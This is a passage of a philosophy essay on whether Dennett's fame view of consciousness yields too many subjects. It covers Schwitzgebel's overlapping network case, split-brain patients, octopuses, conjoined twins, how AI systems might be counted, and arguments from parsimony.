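Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a program that produces conscious experience. We draw an imaginary plane lengthwise through every wire and component, insert a thin sheet of insulation along it, and then pull the two halves apart. This leaves two computers and, by Duplication, two streams of experience. Drawing the plane changes nothing physical, and the last step only separates two systems that already work independently. Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins when the insulation goes in. Until then, current blocked in the upper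 half of a wire would flow through the lower half instead, so the halves could not compute separately.

He then considers partial copies. If an engineer doubles each small component but joins each pair's outputs before they reach the next pair, no second experience arises, because no pair does enough by itself. A second experience arises only if the added circuitry is insulated from the original and extensive enough to produce experience on its own.

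Neighbouring groups in the network fail this test. Group 2 contains only one person who is not in group 1, and one person would not produce an experience alone. Its other million members are also in group 1, so they are not copies of anyone there. Groups at opposite ends of the line share only two members, but they are not insulated from each other either, because person 500,000 in the first group and person 1,400,000 in the last can record each other.

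So someone can accept everything Bostrom says about copied brains and still deny that the experience of the bell occurs a million times in the network. His test is of limited use here because he designed it for systems that run the same program twice, and the network as a whole is not two copies of anything. The test doesn't determine how many subjects there are, but it removes the most natural reason for thinking each group has a separate experience of the bell.

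For there to be a million separate experiences, a single process would have to produce many at once. Edralis considers this possibility for brains and suggests that it might help with cases in which two people fuse. The resulting brain could produce two experiences with the same content, one for each original person. Edralis adds that we do not seem to believe brains work like this. The bell would have to produce a million experiences instead of two, with no history of separate people to explain why.

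### Subjects that share one consciousness

The groups may share a single experience rather than each having a copy of it. Philosophers have developed this idea for a more familiar puzzle. Many believe that a person is distinct from their body, since the body can outlast the person, for example in a permanent vegetative state. But the body has the same brain as the person, so it should be able to think too, and there appear to be two thinkers instead of one.

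Sutton, in *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem*, accepts that both thinkers exist but denies that they produce twice as much thought as one would. She compares thought to weight. If your body weighs 150 pounds and your arm weighs nine, a scale shows 150 pounds, not 159, because the arm's weight is already part of the body's. Sutton calls a quantity "non-summative" if we get the right total for two things by adding their amounts and subtracting whatever they share. In her view, thinking is non-summative wherever two thinkers use the same physical parts to think.

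Her argument starts from the claim that thinking depends on those parts, so that it cannot change unless they or their arrangement change. Suppose some parts make up one object, and that object then becomes part of a larger one without any internal change. If the amount of thinking doubled, it would have changed although the parts on which it depends had not. So it stays the same, however many objects contain those parts. (If the shared thought is a pain, Sutton is inclined to count pains, not the beings who have them.)

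Roelofs, in *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, applies Sutton's idea to a person and their brain. Both are conscious, but the brain's consciousness is nothing in addition to the person's. Roelofs describes them as "two subjects sharing one stream of consciousness". Containing a conscious brain is not enough to share its experiences, or the solar system would share yours. On Roelofs's account, a whole shares a part's experience to the extent that the experience is sensitive to, controls and is coordinated with the rest of the whole.

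This makes the large count of subjects in the network much less alarming. Two neighbouring groups together contain only 1,000,002 people, and all million groups together contain two million, as many as the two planets did. If experience behaves like weight, relinking the network adds many subjects without increasing the amount of experience in proportion.

Francescotti (2017), in *Mental Excess and the Constitution View of Persons*, is not convinced that sharing solves the problem, as Sutton proposes. He agrees that two thinkers in one place are worrying only if there is too much thought. But he argues that if a person and a body are distinct and both are in pain, then the person's being in pain and the body's being in pain are two different conditions of the world, even if philosophers choose to call them a single event.

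Sutton partly anticipates this by granting that the two share a basis only for thinking and for particular thoughts, not for having a property. So the disagreement is about whether a second owner of the same thought is already one too many. Sutton seems to have the better case on the complaint that a theory creates subjects too easily. Relinking some processes would be startling if it produced a million new experiences, but not if it only produced a million ways of drawing a boundary around the same experience.

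Her model is also hard to use here because, on the fame view, an experience depends on its audience, and each group is a slightly different audience. This hardly matters for neighbouring groups, because the million people they share would surely be enough to make the bell famous in both. But groups 1 and 1,000,000 share only two people, who could not make anything famous by themselves. If those groups hear the same bell, that is because one process reaches two almost separate audiences, as in Schwitzgebel's Overlap case. Sutton's argument from shared parts doesn't cover groups that overlap so little.

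Suppose, however, that there is only one experience of the bell. Then Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition gives far fewer than a million subjects, because groups with exactly the same experiences share one bundle. In the example, groups 1 to 400,000 share the bundle of the cookie and the bell, and the last 400,001 groups share the bundle of the bell and the airplane. The groups in the middle have the bell alone, which is not a subject because it leaves out experiences that are had together with it. The definition therefore gives two subjects, who share the experience of the bell.

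This way of counting gives at most 11 subjects, as long as the strict standard of fame applies. Moving along the line, each largest bundle ends when one of its contents disappears. Two different largest bundles cannot end with the same disappearance, because both would be included in the contents famous in the last group before it, and a largest bundle cannot be part of a larger one. So each subject corresponds to a different disappearing content, and there are at most 11 contents.

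### What could be famous and what is

The network therefore contains a million subjects or at most 11, depending on whether we count the groups in which contents could be famous or the bundles of contents that are actually famous. The number of groups depends only on the wiring, while the number of bundles changes from moment to moment. If we count bundles, there is one subject when only the bell is famous, and there are two when the cookie and the airplane become famous too.

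Dennett insists on actual influence, which favours counting what is actually famous, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition of a subject favours the same. The number of subjects would then keep changing, as we should expect if subjects are momentary bundles, though this would be disturbing if they were people.

Bostrom's copper computer doesn't show that the other choice is right. No current crosses the imaginary plane, yet the computer is one system because current would cross if something blocked its path. Bostrom concludes that facts about what would happen seem crucial to telling minds apart. But in his example the unused paths explain why there is one mind and not two. It doesn't follow that unused paths can also create additional minds where the same processes already have an experience.

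Schwitzgebel's complaint that subjects are too easy to multiply is strongest when we count possible audiences, since adding one person to the line always adds another audience. It is much weaker when we count actual bundles. The newcomer usually adds no bundle, because someone else would have to lose fame somewhere before a twelfth content could reach a whole group. This holds as long as persons 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 belong to every group. In a longer line, groups far apart can fill their slots separately. A defender of the fame view who gives this reply must also accept a demanding standard of fame, because the looser one allows many more bundles.

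### Counting nearly identical subjects as one

A critic may still want to count groups and find a way to make a million of them less impressive. David Lewis offers one in his 1993 paper "Many, but Almost One". He discusses a shedding cat whose loose hairs may or may not be parts of it. Each way of including or leaving out the hairs gives a cat-shaped thing with a good claim to be the cat. One of his proposals is that, strictly speaking, there are many of these things, but they overlap so much that we may count them as one for ordinary purposes.

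This works well for the cat because any two candidates differ by only a few hairs. In the network, small differences between neighbours add up along the line, so we would have to set a limit. We could call two groups nearly identical if they share at least 99% of their combined membership. Groups then count as one when they are no more than 5,025 places apart, and it takes 199 clusters to cover the line, or 19 if the limit is 90%.

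Both limits are arbitrary, and neither determines where one cluster ends and the next begins. Making the first cluster shorter, for example, would move every later boundary. Two neighbouring groups on either side of a boundary would count as different subjects, even though they are closer to each other than to most of the groups in their own clusters. Lewis's proposal is a sensible way to count cats, but it doesn't determine how to divide a line that has no gaps.

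### Weighting the count by overlap

We could also give similar groups less weight, without deciding which of them are the same. Ecologists do something comparable when they measure the diversity of a forest, since ten species of oak are less varied than ten species from different families. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised a set of diversity measures that take such similarities into account. Their measure of order 2 is one divided by the average similarity between two items chosen at random, where the same item can be chosen twice.

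Leinster and Cobbold did not propose this as a way to count subjects, so this use is only an experiment. The items are mutual groups with equal weight, and the similarity of two groups is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. If we pick a group at random twice in the two-planet case, half the time we get the same group, with a similarity of 1, and half the time we get different groups, with a similarity of 0. The average is 0.5, so the weighted count is 2. In the Overlap case, the two groups share 100,000 of two million people, so their similarity is 0.05. The average rises to 0.525 and the count falls to about 1.90.

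For Within a Million, N stands for 1,000,000. Two groups d places apart share N + 1 − d members out of N + 1 + d. If x = d/N, their similarity is very nearly (1 − x)/(1 + x). Short distances are more common than long ones, so a distance of x has weight 2(1 − x). The average similarity is therefore the integral of 2(1 − x)²/(1 + x) from 0 to 1, which equals 8 ln 2 − 5, or about 0.545. The reciprocal of this average is about 1.83.

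The same method works for the wiring in which two million fully linked people form a million pairs and each person loses only the link to their partner. Two groups chosen at random include the same person from about half of the pairs, so they share about 500,000 of the 1,500,000 people who are in at least one of them.

| Wiring | Mutual groups | Average similarity | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
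| Two separate groups | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Overlap | 2 | 0.525 | 1.90 |
| Within a Million | 1,000,000 | 0.545 | 1.83 |
| Everyone linked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links cut between partners | 2 to the power of 1,000,000 | 0.333 | 3 |

In some ways these are the numbers we would hope for. The count for Within a Million falls between one and two, and tiny changes in wiring no longer affect the count much. If two people in the fully linked network lose their links to each other, the weighted count rises only to about 1.0000005, instead of doubling. Subjects are also no longer easy to produce. Adding another million people to the Within a Million line raises the count from 1.83 to about 3.04, close to the 3 we would get for three separate planets.

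The last row of the table is harder to accept, because a network in which each person can record everyone but one gets a higher count than two planets with no contact. The measure is sensitive to the number of different combinations of members, even when no part of the network is isolated from the rest. The result also depends on the choice of items. If we use ranges instead of mutual groups, Within a Million gets about 1.53.

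Most importantly, the measure compares groups by the members they share, not the experiences. To compare experiences, we can apply it to the groups' contents instead. With the cookie, the bell and the airplane famous as before, two groups with different pairs of contents share one content out of three, and a group with only the bell shares one out of two with either of them. The weighted count is then about 1.60. If the cookie and the airplane fade, leaving only the bell, this count falls to 1, while the count based on members stays at 1.83.

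## Checking whether real brains or machines are wired this way

All the counts so far are for an imaginary network. The fame view makes it easy to qualify as a subject, but it is profligate only if real brains or machines are wired similarly.

### What a real system would need

A real system would resemble the Within a Million case only if a content could be famous among some of its processes but not others. If every content either fades where it starts or reaches the whole system, there is one audience and at most one subject. The audiences would also have to shift gradually, so that neighbouring processes reach nearly the same audience while distant ones reach almost separate audiences. An abrupt shift would give two subjects, either separate or overlapping, as in Schwitzgebel's simpler wirings.

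The system must also lack a hub, meaning a set of processes that takes in contents from everywhere and sends them back out everywhere. Persons 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 are linked to everyone, and they would act as a hub if people in the model passed anything on. But people can record only another person's temperature, not that person's records. If they could record each other's records, the state of person 1 could reach person 2,000,000 in two steps, through person 1,000,000. Even on a line of three million people, where nobody can record everyone, a state could get from one end to the other in three steps.

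A wiring diagram full of short connections would be weak evidence for a long chain of subjects, because neurons pass signals on. In a sheet of tissue where each cell connects mainly with its neighbours, the links shift gradually from place to place, but a signal could still cross the whole sheet by relay. We would also need to know that contents lose their influence as they travel.

### Whether fame in the human brain is all or nothing

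If workspace theorists are right about ignition, contents in the human brain are rarely only partly famous. These theorists attribute ignition to two-way connections between distant brain areas. Once a content excites enough of these areas, they keep one another active, whereas weaker activity dies away. In *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, Schwitzgebel calls the claim defensible on the evidence but not decisively established.

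Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for such a jump in the response to faint sounds. They played short French vowels in continuous noise to 20 people, at five levels around the limit of hearing, and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. In one session, the participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In another, they heard the same sounds but had only unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic.

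Averaging responses across trials hides any jump. Suppose the average response to a vowel near the limit of hearing is 5. The brain might respond at about 5 every time, or at 0 on half the trials and 10 on the other half. Only the second pattern contains a jump. If the brain follows that pattern, its responses should vary most from trial to trial near the limit of hearing, and less for sounds that people nearly always hear or nearly always miss.

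Sergent and colleagues found this peak in variability, but only in part of the response. For the first 250 milliseconds, a gradual model fitted the activity best. Between about 250 and 700 milliseconds, the activity was in either a low state or a high state. In the low state it hardly depended on the strength of the missed vowel, while in the high state it continued to rise with the vowel's strength. The state on a given trial predicted well above chance whether the participant would report hearing anything.

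The two states also appeared when participants had no task involving the sounds. At random moments in that session, participants answered an on-screen question about what was on their mind, and they chose the sound in 19% of their answers. Their brain state after the preceding vowel predicted whether they would choose it, so the jump probably doesn't come only from deciding what to report.

On this evidence, a sound either triggers late brain activity or doesn't, as ignition requires. But that activity can occur without spreading through the whole workspace. When participants had no task, the vowels no longer activated an area involved in planning movements. Sergent and colleagues suggest that a consciously heard sound spreads through a "global playground", a broad network that is only part of the workspace, and that decision processes join in when there is something to decide. They acknowledge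 that scalp recordings locate activity poorly. Without a task, the late activity might have stayed within the temporal lobes.

A jump of this kind is compatible with the Within a Million case. Each content there could be either obscure or famous throughout a group, with nothing in between, and the groups would still overlap along the line. To rule out the case, an experimenter would have to show that all the contents that take hold at one time reach the same processes. Comparing the two sessions can't show this, because changing the task may have changed which processes every content reaches.

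*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, by the Cogitate Consortium, on where conscious contents go in the brain. The experiment compared workspace theory with integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as an integrated whole. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count against them, and researchers who favoured neither collected and analysed the data.

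The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging and measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains.

Workspace theory predicted a brief burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, and another after it vanished, because the blank screen is new content for the workspace. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when pictures appeared, but none recorded the predicted pair of bursts. Ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect the pattern. A less restrictive search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted. Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because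 the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony it predicted within the back of the cortex.

All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones and cannot show whether fame comes in degrees or is all or nothing. The missing second burst is a problem for the workspace account of how experience gets updated, but not for a fame theory that does not require the prefrontal cortex to ignite.

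Which information reached which areas matters more for counting subjects. A computer could distinguish faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using signals from the prefrontal electrodes, and with over 95% accuracy using signals from electrodes further back. The electrodes further back also revealed which way a face was turned, with about 95% accuracy when the researchers pooled trials, but the prefrontal ones did not. If the participants saw which way the faces were turned, as they presumably did, then a content can be conscious even though a large part of the brain has no detectable record of it. The electrodes might have missed such a record, since the study did not record from single neurons. But the result fits the fame view, which allows a content to be well known in one region and obscure in another.

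Partial fame of this sort doesn't create extra subjects by itself. Suppose the back of the brain has the category and orientation of a face, while the front has only the category. The front's contents are then part of a larger bundle, so Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition gives one subject. There would be a second subject only if the front had a content of its own that was not had together with the orientation.

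*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of these results. It argues that the more important lesson concerns what researchers measure, and not just how vague the theories are. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the two theories in monkeys and mice. Ferrante and colleagues expect animal studies to complement their own, which had to rely on coarser recordings.

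### Split-brain patients

Ordinary human brains thus provide some evidence of partial fame but none of a long chain. Brains with weaker links between their parts might be better candidates. In the most familiar cases, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to treat epilepsy. When shown different things on the left and right, these patients can say what is on the right and draw what is on the left, but not the other way round.

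The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that these patients have two conscious minds, and her book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018) is the fullest defence of this view. In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) use her argument to illustrate what they call the duplication strategy, one of two ways to test whether an animal contains more than one subject.

The strategy begins with people who have lost the use of an entire hemisphere and remain conscious. If we ignore a split-brain patient's left hemisphere, the rest is physically just like a person who has lost the use of the left hemisphere, and the same is true of the right. So each of the two systems we get this way is enough for consciousness. This doesn't yet show that there are two subjects, because the systems might work together so closely that they support only one, as they presumably do in most people.

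The next step is therefore to ask whether the experiences are had together. Schechter's evidence is that the patient can use two contents jointly, for speech, reasoning or action, if the same hemisphere handles both, but not if different hemispheres do. She concludes that experiences are unified within each hemisphere but not across hemispheres. As Gottlieb and Fischer point out, the great advantage of this strategy is that it doesn't require settling on a theory of consciousness first.

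The step from joint use to unity is the weak point. Bayne and Chalmers offered a reading on which a split-brain patient's experiences remain unified even though the patient cannot use them jointly. Others, including the philosopher Michael Tye, hold that there are two subjects only while an experiment keeps the hemispheres' information apart. Joseph Gottlieb summarised the evidence for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, and gave a probability of up to 0.1 that there is more than one subject in the split-brain case.

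Patients don't usually talk as if there were two of them, but this is weaker evidence for a single subject than it seems. In a blog post also called *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter argues that each hemisphere's system has its own thoughts about "I" but doesn't use them to distinguish itself from the other. People ordinarily tell themselves apart from others by the body they feel and move, and these two thinkers share a body.

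If Schechter is right, a split brain is wired most like Schwitzgebel's pair of separate planets, or possibly like Overlap. The hemispheres are still connected below the cortex, which may let them share emotions and some visual information about their surroundings. A shared mood would be like the bell in Overlap. Either way, no gradual series of audiences runs from one hemisphere to the other.

Surgeons sometimes cut only part of the corpus callosum, but this does not supply the missing series, because a few remaining links between two large groups do not make a long chain. Suppose that each hemisphere contains a million processes, all linked to one another, and that each process also has one link to its counterpart on the other side. The mutual-group rule then gives 1,000,002 groups: two groups of a million and a million pairs. With three processes on each side, it gives five. A pair of processes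 can hardly make anything famous, so anyone who applies the rule to a brain must also set a minimum size for a subject, and any sensible minimum leaves only the two large groups. A minimum size removes none of the million groups in Within a Million, because each is as large as a planet.

In Within a Million, if a planet of 1,000,001 people is enough for consciousness, then so is each window on the line, since everyone inside it can record everyone else, just as on the planet. By the duplication strategy, then, a million systems would each be enough. But to show that neighbouring windows contain different subjects, we would need contents in one that are not experienced together with contents in the other, and there are seldom any. It is much easier to show this for windows at opposite ends of the line.

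Some animals, including birds, lack a corpus callosum. Gottlieb and Fischer quote a suggestion by Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton that every bird might be a pair of subjects in close cooperation. That would double the number of bird subjects, a large increase by everyday standards, but there would still be only two per bird.

### The Hogan twins

The Hogan twins are the reverse case, two people joined at the head rather than one person divided. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, their brains overlap, they have different personalities, and each can report the other's sensory experiences.

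The twins' different personalities suggest that much of each twin's mental life is private, so they are probably not a single subject. If a taste in one twin's mouth is a single experience that both twins have, their case is a real example of Overlap, and transitivity fails whenever each twin also has a private thought at that moment. But a signal might instead cross from one brain to the other and produce a second taste there, in which case the twins would be two subjects with similar experiences but no shared ones.

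On either account, we should expect a correct report from the second twin. It would help to know whether the taste affects both twins in the same way and at the same moment. If it reached one of them later and in an altered form, that would point to a second experience. Even that might not be decisive, because a single process can affect two populations at different speeds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the case to ask whether every possible pair of twins joined at the head must contain exactly one subject or exactly two. There is room for doubt between one subject and two, but nothing known about the twins suggests a long series of overlapping subjects.

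### Octopuses

About 350 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in its arms, or nearly 44 million in each. The central brain sends out general commands, and the arms work out the details of most movements themselves. They also store some standard movements, such as bringing food to the mouth. A severed arm still responds to touch. Philosophers and biologists have therefore asked whether an octopus contains nine subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm.

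The duplication strategy doesn't help with an octopus arm, because the arm is not a duplicate of anything we already know to be conscious. Gottlieb and Fischer therefore consider a "mind-first" strategy, in which an investigator counts minds before asking whether they are conscious. This takes three steps, each of which requires a disputed theory: deciding which processes are mental, finding a relation that holds between mental states only if they belong to the same mind, and asking of each mind whether any of its states are conscious.

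The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has made the most detailed case for separate minds in octopus arms. She groups mental states into minds by which systems can work independently, and cites the abilities of severed arms. Gottlieb and Fischer object that these abilities are evidence about an injured octopus rather than an intact one. By similar reasoning, an ordinary person would have two minds because a surgeon could separate the hemispheres.

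They find Schechter's test for human minds more promising. On her view, states of one mind can affect each other directly, while states of different minds do so only indirectly, through actions and perceptions. In an experiment that Tamar Gutnick and colleagues published in 2011, octopuses guided a single arm through a maze using visual information that only the central brain had. This suggests that the brain and arms are in direct contact, so the brain and the guided arm seem to belong to one mind, at least during this task.

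There is also no good evidence that the arms are conscious on their own. A severed arm withdraws from a pinprick, but so does the leg of a person with a spinal injury who feels nothing in it. When a researcher injects acid into an arm, information about the injury seems to go to the central brain for processing, which suggests that the octopus, not the arm itself, feels the pain. Gottlieb and Fischer add that, on workspace theory, an arm would need its own workspace to be conscious, and nobody has found one.

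This last argument is less effective against a fame theorist. Fame does not require a workspace, and a touch that influences much of what an arm does might be famous among the arm's own processes. Whether the arm is then a subject depends on how many processes the touch must influence to be famous, which Dennett never specified. A low minimum would also count many groups of neurons within human brains as subjects, although Rethink Priorities' *Do brains contain many conscious subsystems* considers it highly unlikely that many such groups stand in the right relationships. Fame theorists have to set a minimum, and until they do, an octopus could count as one subject or nine.

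In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Gottlieb gives a probability of 0.025 to the hypothesis that octopuses normally house up to nine welfare subjects, so that any harm or benefit to an octopus has nine times the expected impact. He gives 0.035 to the hypothesis that this happens only in rare conditions, such as when an octopus has lost all its arms or when its brain is not controlling them.

Both numbers are about welfare subjects, which Gottlieb defines as beings that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. An arm that felt a touch without finding it pleasant or unpleasant would be a subject in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's sense but not a welfare subject. The probability that an octopus contains more than one bundle of experiences could therefore be higher than either number, though Gottlieb sees no positive evidence that the arms have any experience. He also assumes one subject per animal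 unless there is strong evidence against it. Someone who starts without that assumption might reasonably reach higher probabilities from the same experiments.

The octopus looks more like a chain than the other cases do because a ring of nerve tissue connects the tops of its eight arms. If each arm shared its contents only with the arms on either side, there would be eight overlapping pairs, arranged in a circle with no natural break. If the central brain also shared contents with every arm, there would still be eight groups, each containing the brain and two adjacent arms. But Carls-Diamante thinks the ring might integrate information from all eight arms, in which case the arms together would form one subject. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that someone could still count eight by allowing experiences that belong to different subjects to be unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition rules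 that out, because under it unified experiences belong to the same subject. Even the most generous version of the ring gives eight or nine subjects, not thousands.

### Counting AI systems

Machines are different because engineers choose how to connect them. Recent work on how many AI systems there are, or will be, mostly avoids the question of experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) counts systems with enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. Shiller expects there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. These figures depend on what he counts as one system. If a single model on one group of processors provides a hundred people with virtual friends, he counts a hundred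 individuals, one for each role that a user encounters. He could have counted hardware instead, but the same hardware can run different models, and a program can move, copy itself or split into two versions with separate histories.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection should count legally as one agent or eighteen. They separate "thin" identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out lasting units with coherent goals that penalties could influence. A swarm of copies with one goal might count as one unit, and their reasons do not depend on whether any of the copies is conscious. Neither way of counting shows how many bundles of experience there are, if any. Copying also does not produce the wiring that causes the trouble.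 A million copies that never communicate are like a million separate planets, and so are a hundred conversations on the same processors if nothing in one affects another. To imitate the Within a Million case, an engineer would have to let each agent read the states of a limited range of neighbours, shift that range slightly from one agent to the next, and prevent the agents from passing on what they had read.

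## Deciding what a large number of subjects shows

No known brain or machine has the wiring of the Within a Million case, so critics of the fame view cannot yet object that it implies the world is full of subjects. They can still object that it would make subjects too easy to produce. Whether this counts against the view depends on the critic's other beliefs.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

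The complaint rests on a conflict between four claims:

1. A group of processes is a subject if it is large enough and some content is famous within it.
2. Different groups of this kind are different subjects.
3. The number of subjects in a place is always a definite whole number.
4. Nobody can turn two subjects into a million merely by relinking their processes.

Each claim looks reasonable by itself, but Within a Million contains a million mutual groups, each as large as one of the original planets. If the sound of a bell is famous in all of them, and each group is a separate subject, then relinking has produced a million subjects.

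An opponent of the fame view will deny that fame is enough to make a subject. Someone who likes the view but not the number can deny that different groups are always different subjects, perhaps by adopting an exclusion rule, which counts only some of the overlapping candidates as subjects. Schwitzgebel gives up the assumption that subjects come in whole numbers. Schwitzgebel and Nelson list Thomas Nagel, Bostrom and Roelofs among philosophers with similar views, and Schechter among those who object. A fame theorist could also accept the large number of subjects and keep the other three claims.

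Dropping the claim that subjects come in whole numbers does not by itself remove the conflict. If each of the million groups is definitely a subject, and definitely a different one from all the others, then there are definitely at least a million subjects. To avoid this, Schwitzgebel also has to say that it can be indefinite whether two overlapping groups are two subjects or one. That is plausible for neighbours on the line, but it weakens the claim that different groups are different subjects.

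The conflict also arises for theories other than the fame view. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe a workspace that sends information to two clusters of processes, three in cluster A and four in cluster B. Some information reaches all seven processes, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches only one process in each cluster. They find the same conflict in higher-order theories, on which an experience is conscious if another mental state represents it in the right way, because several higher-order systems might track partly overlapping sets of states. We could therefore replace "famous" in the list with "broadcast" or "represented by a higher-order system", and a suitable network would produce the same conflict. In 2024 Schwitzgebel still described workspace theory as committed to neat bundles. He and Nelson now name integrated information theory as the exception, since its mathematics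 always gives a whole number of subjects.

Large numbers of subjects can arise even without an unusual network. Segal's *Materialism and Mental Manyism* discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Peter Unger first raised about clouds. It is the same puzzle as with Lewis's shedding cat, except that there are millions of candidates for being the cloud. Unger later used the puzzle to argue against materialism about human beings. If you are a material object, millions of objects that differ from you by a few particles are where you are, and they all seem to be conscious if you are.

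Anyone who rejects the fame view because it allows too many subjects should therefore check that its replacement allows fewer. But while Unger's candidates, like the cat's, are similar enough to count as one for everyday purposes, groups at opposite ends of Schwitzgebel's line are not.

### Whether subjects have to be expensive

The claim that a subject must require many processes gets its support from Schwitzgebel's simpler wirings, which suggest that each subject requires about a million.

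Within a Million doesn't reduce the number of processes each subject needs, since every group on the line still has 1,000,001 members. If groups could not share members, a million of them would need about a trillion processes. Two million are enough because the average process belongs to about 500,000 groups. So requiring many processes per subject limits the total number of subjects only if we also assume that no process can belong to two subjects. That assumption is already false in the Overlap case, where two subjects share 100,000 processes, and two overlapping subjects are much less shocking than a million.

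The number of committees a group can form depends heavily on whether committees can share members. Ten people can form 1,023 committees if any selection of one or more of them can be a committee. If each committee needs at least five members, they can still form 638. But if nobody may sit on more than one, they can fill at most two committees of that size. Under the first rule, an eleventh person would make another 1,024 committees possible, yet nobody thinks this is a flaw in our idea of a committee.

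Within a Million is more restrictive than this, because only runs of neighbours qualify. If the ten people sit in a row and a committee must consist of five neighbours, there are six possible committees. Similarly, a month of thirty days contains 26 periods of five consecutive days, but only six of them can fit without overlapping. When things can overlap, a limited amount of material can usually contain many of them, even if each one needs a lot of it.

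The critic's best answer is that a subject is more than a grouping. We can decide which selections of people to call committees, but not whether there is something it is like to be a group of processes. Segal similarly argues that people can't dismiss millions of extra conscious subjects as easily as millions of extra clouds, whose exact number makes no practical, moral or experiential difference. He also argues that consciousness, unlike being a tree, doesn't seem to be vague: "Either it's lights on inside, or it's lights out." Someone may feel woozy, but feeling woozy is definitely an experience.

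This answer explains why committees might be a poor comparison, but it doesn't establish that subjects are hard to produce. Segal's point about vagueness concerns whether a given thing is conscious. Someone can agree that every group in the network definitely experiences the bell and still wonder whether two neighbouring groups are separate subjects or one.

The critic may also be right that experiences cannot be so easy to produce, but that conflicts with the fame view only if relinking multiplies experiences. It doesn't have to under the strict standard of fame, because a million groups would then have at most 21 different bundles of contents among them, and groups with matching contents may share one experience.

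A follower of Dennett will go further and deny that anything has to be "on inside" beyond a content's influence. If the critic finds that incredible, it is just as incredible for a single planet of a million people, so the objection no longer depends on the number of subjects.

### What simplicity recommends

A critic might instead appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. A million subjects may seem to be more than we need. But philosophers disagree about whether the number of things matters or only the number of kinds of thing.

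David Lewis held in 1973 that a theory should be parsimonious only in the kinds of thing it posits. He wrote that he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", by which he meant keeping down the number of things of each kind. On his view, a theory with a million subjects is no worse than a theory with two, since both posit one kind of thing, which everybody already believes in.

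Nolan (1997) argues in *Quantitative Parsimony* that the number of things a theory posits matters too. One of his examples is the neutrino. Physicists in the 1920s and 1930s found that energy seemed to disappear when an atomic nucleus emitted an electron. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle carried the missing energy away, and Enrico Fermi developed the theory. Seventeen million particles, each with a tiny share of the energy, would have explained the observations equally well. Nolan thinks Pauli and Fermi would have dismissed such a theory.

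His other example comes from chemistry. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen to make two volumes of steam, although we might expect a single volume. Avogadro explained this by supposing that each molecule of oxygen contains two atoms and can divide between two molecules of water. He chose two because it was the smallest number that worked, although four or any other even number would have worked as well if he had adjusted the rest of the theory to match.

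We cannot explain these choices by saying that the extra things would contribute nothing. As Nolan points out, each of the seventeen million neutrinos would carry some of the energy, though there would be more of them than necessary. He also counts each kind of thing separately, because otherwise someone who already believes in infinitely many numbers could add any finite number of neutrinos without increasing the total.

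Nolan's principle is that fewer things are better when all else is equal. For the network, it favours rules that count fewer subjects, so it counts against the mutual-group rule before it counts against the fame view. But the rules are not equally good in other ways. The chain rule, for example, gives the lowest count for Overlap only by joining the cookie to the airplane. Nolan leaves open how much a lower count matters in such cases.

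The principle also concerns what exists if a theory is true. If a theory of seventeen million neutrinos were true, every real decay of the relevant type would have produced that many. The fame view adds no subjects until somebody builds the network. Even if somebody does, Nolan notes that thirty extra things matter less when a theory already includes billions than when it includes one. A million subjects in one machine would similarly add little to the roughly eight billion people alive, though they would be a very large addition to the machine's contents.

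Jonathan Schaffer proposed a different revision of Ockham's razor in 2015. His rule, which he calls the Laser, counts only fundamental things against a theory, not the things that depend on them. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, set out his case and argue against it. Schaffer imagines a physicist, Esther, whose successful theory has 100 types of fundamental particle. Another physicist, Feng, then discovers that ten types of string make up all these particles. Feng believes in everything Esther does, plus the strings, yet his theory is clearly an improvement. Schaffer concludes that it is better because it has fewer fundamental things.

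On the fame view, subjects are dependent things because they consist in processes influencing one another. Two people might agree about every process and every link in the network while one counts two subjects and the other counts a million. By Schaffer's rule, their theories are equally economical. If each subject were fundamental, as an immaterial soul might be, the theory with a million would be less economical, since each additional subject would count fully against it.

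Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reply that Feng's theory is better because it explains everything Esther's does, and her particles too. Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, also reject revisions like Schaffer's, and suggest that Feng's theory may be deeper, more unified or more elegant.

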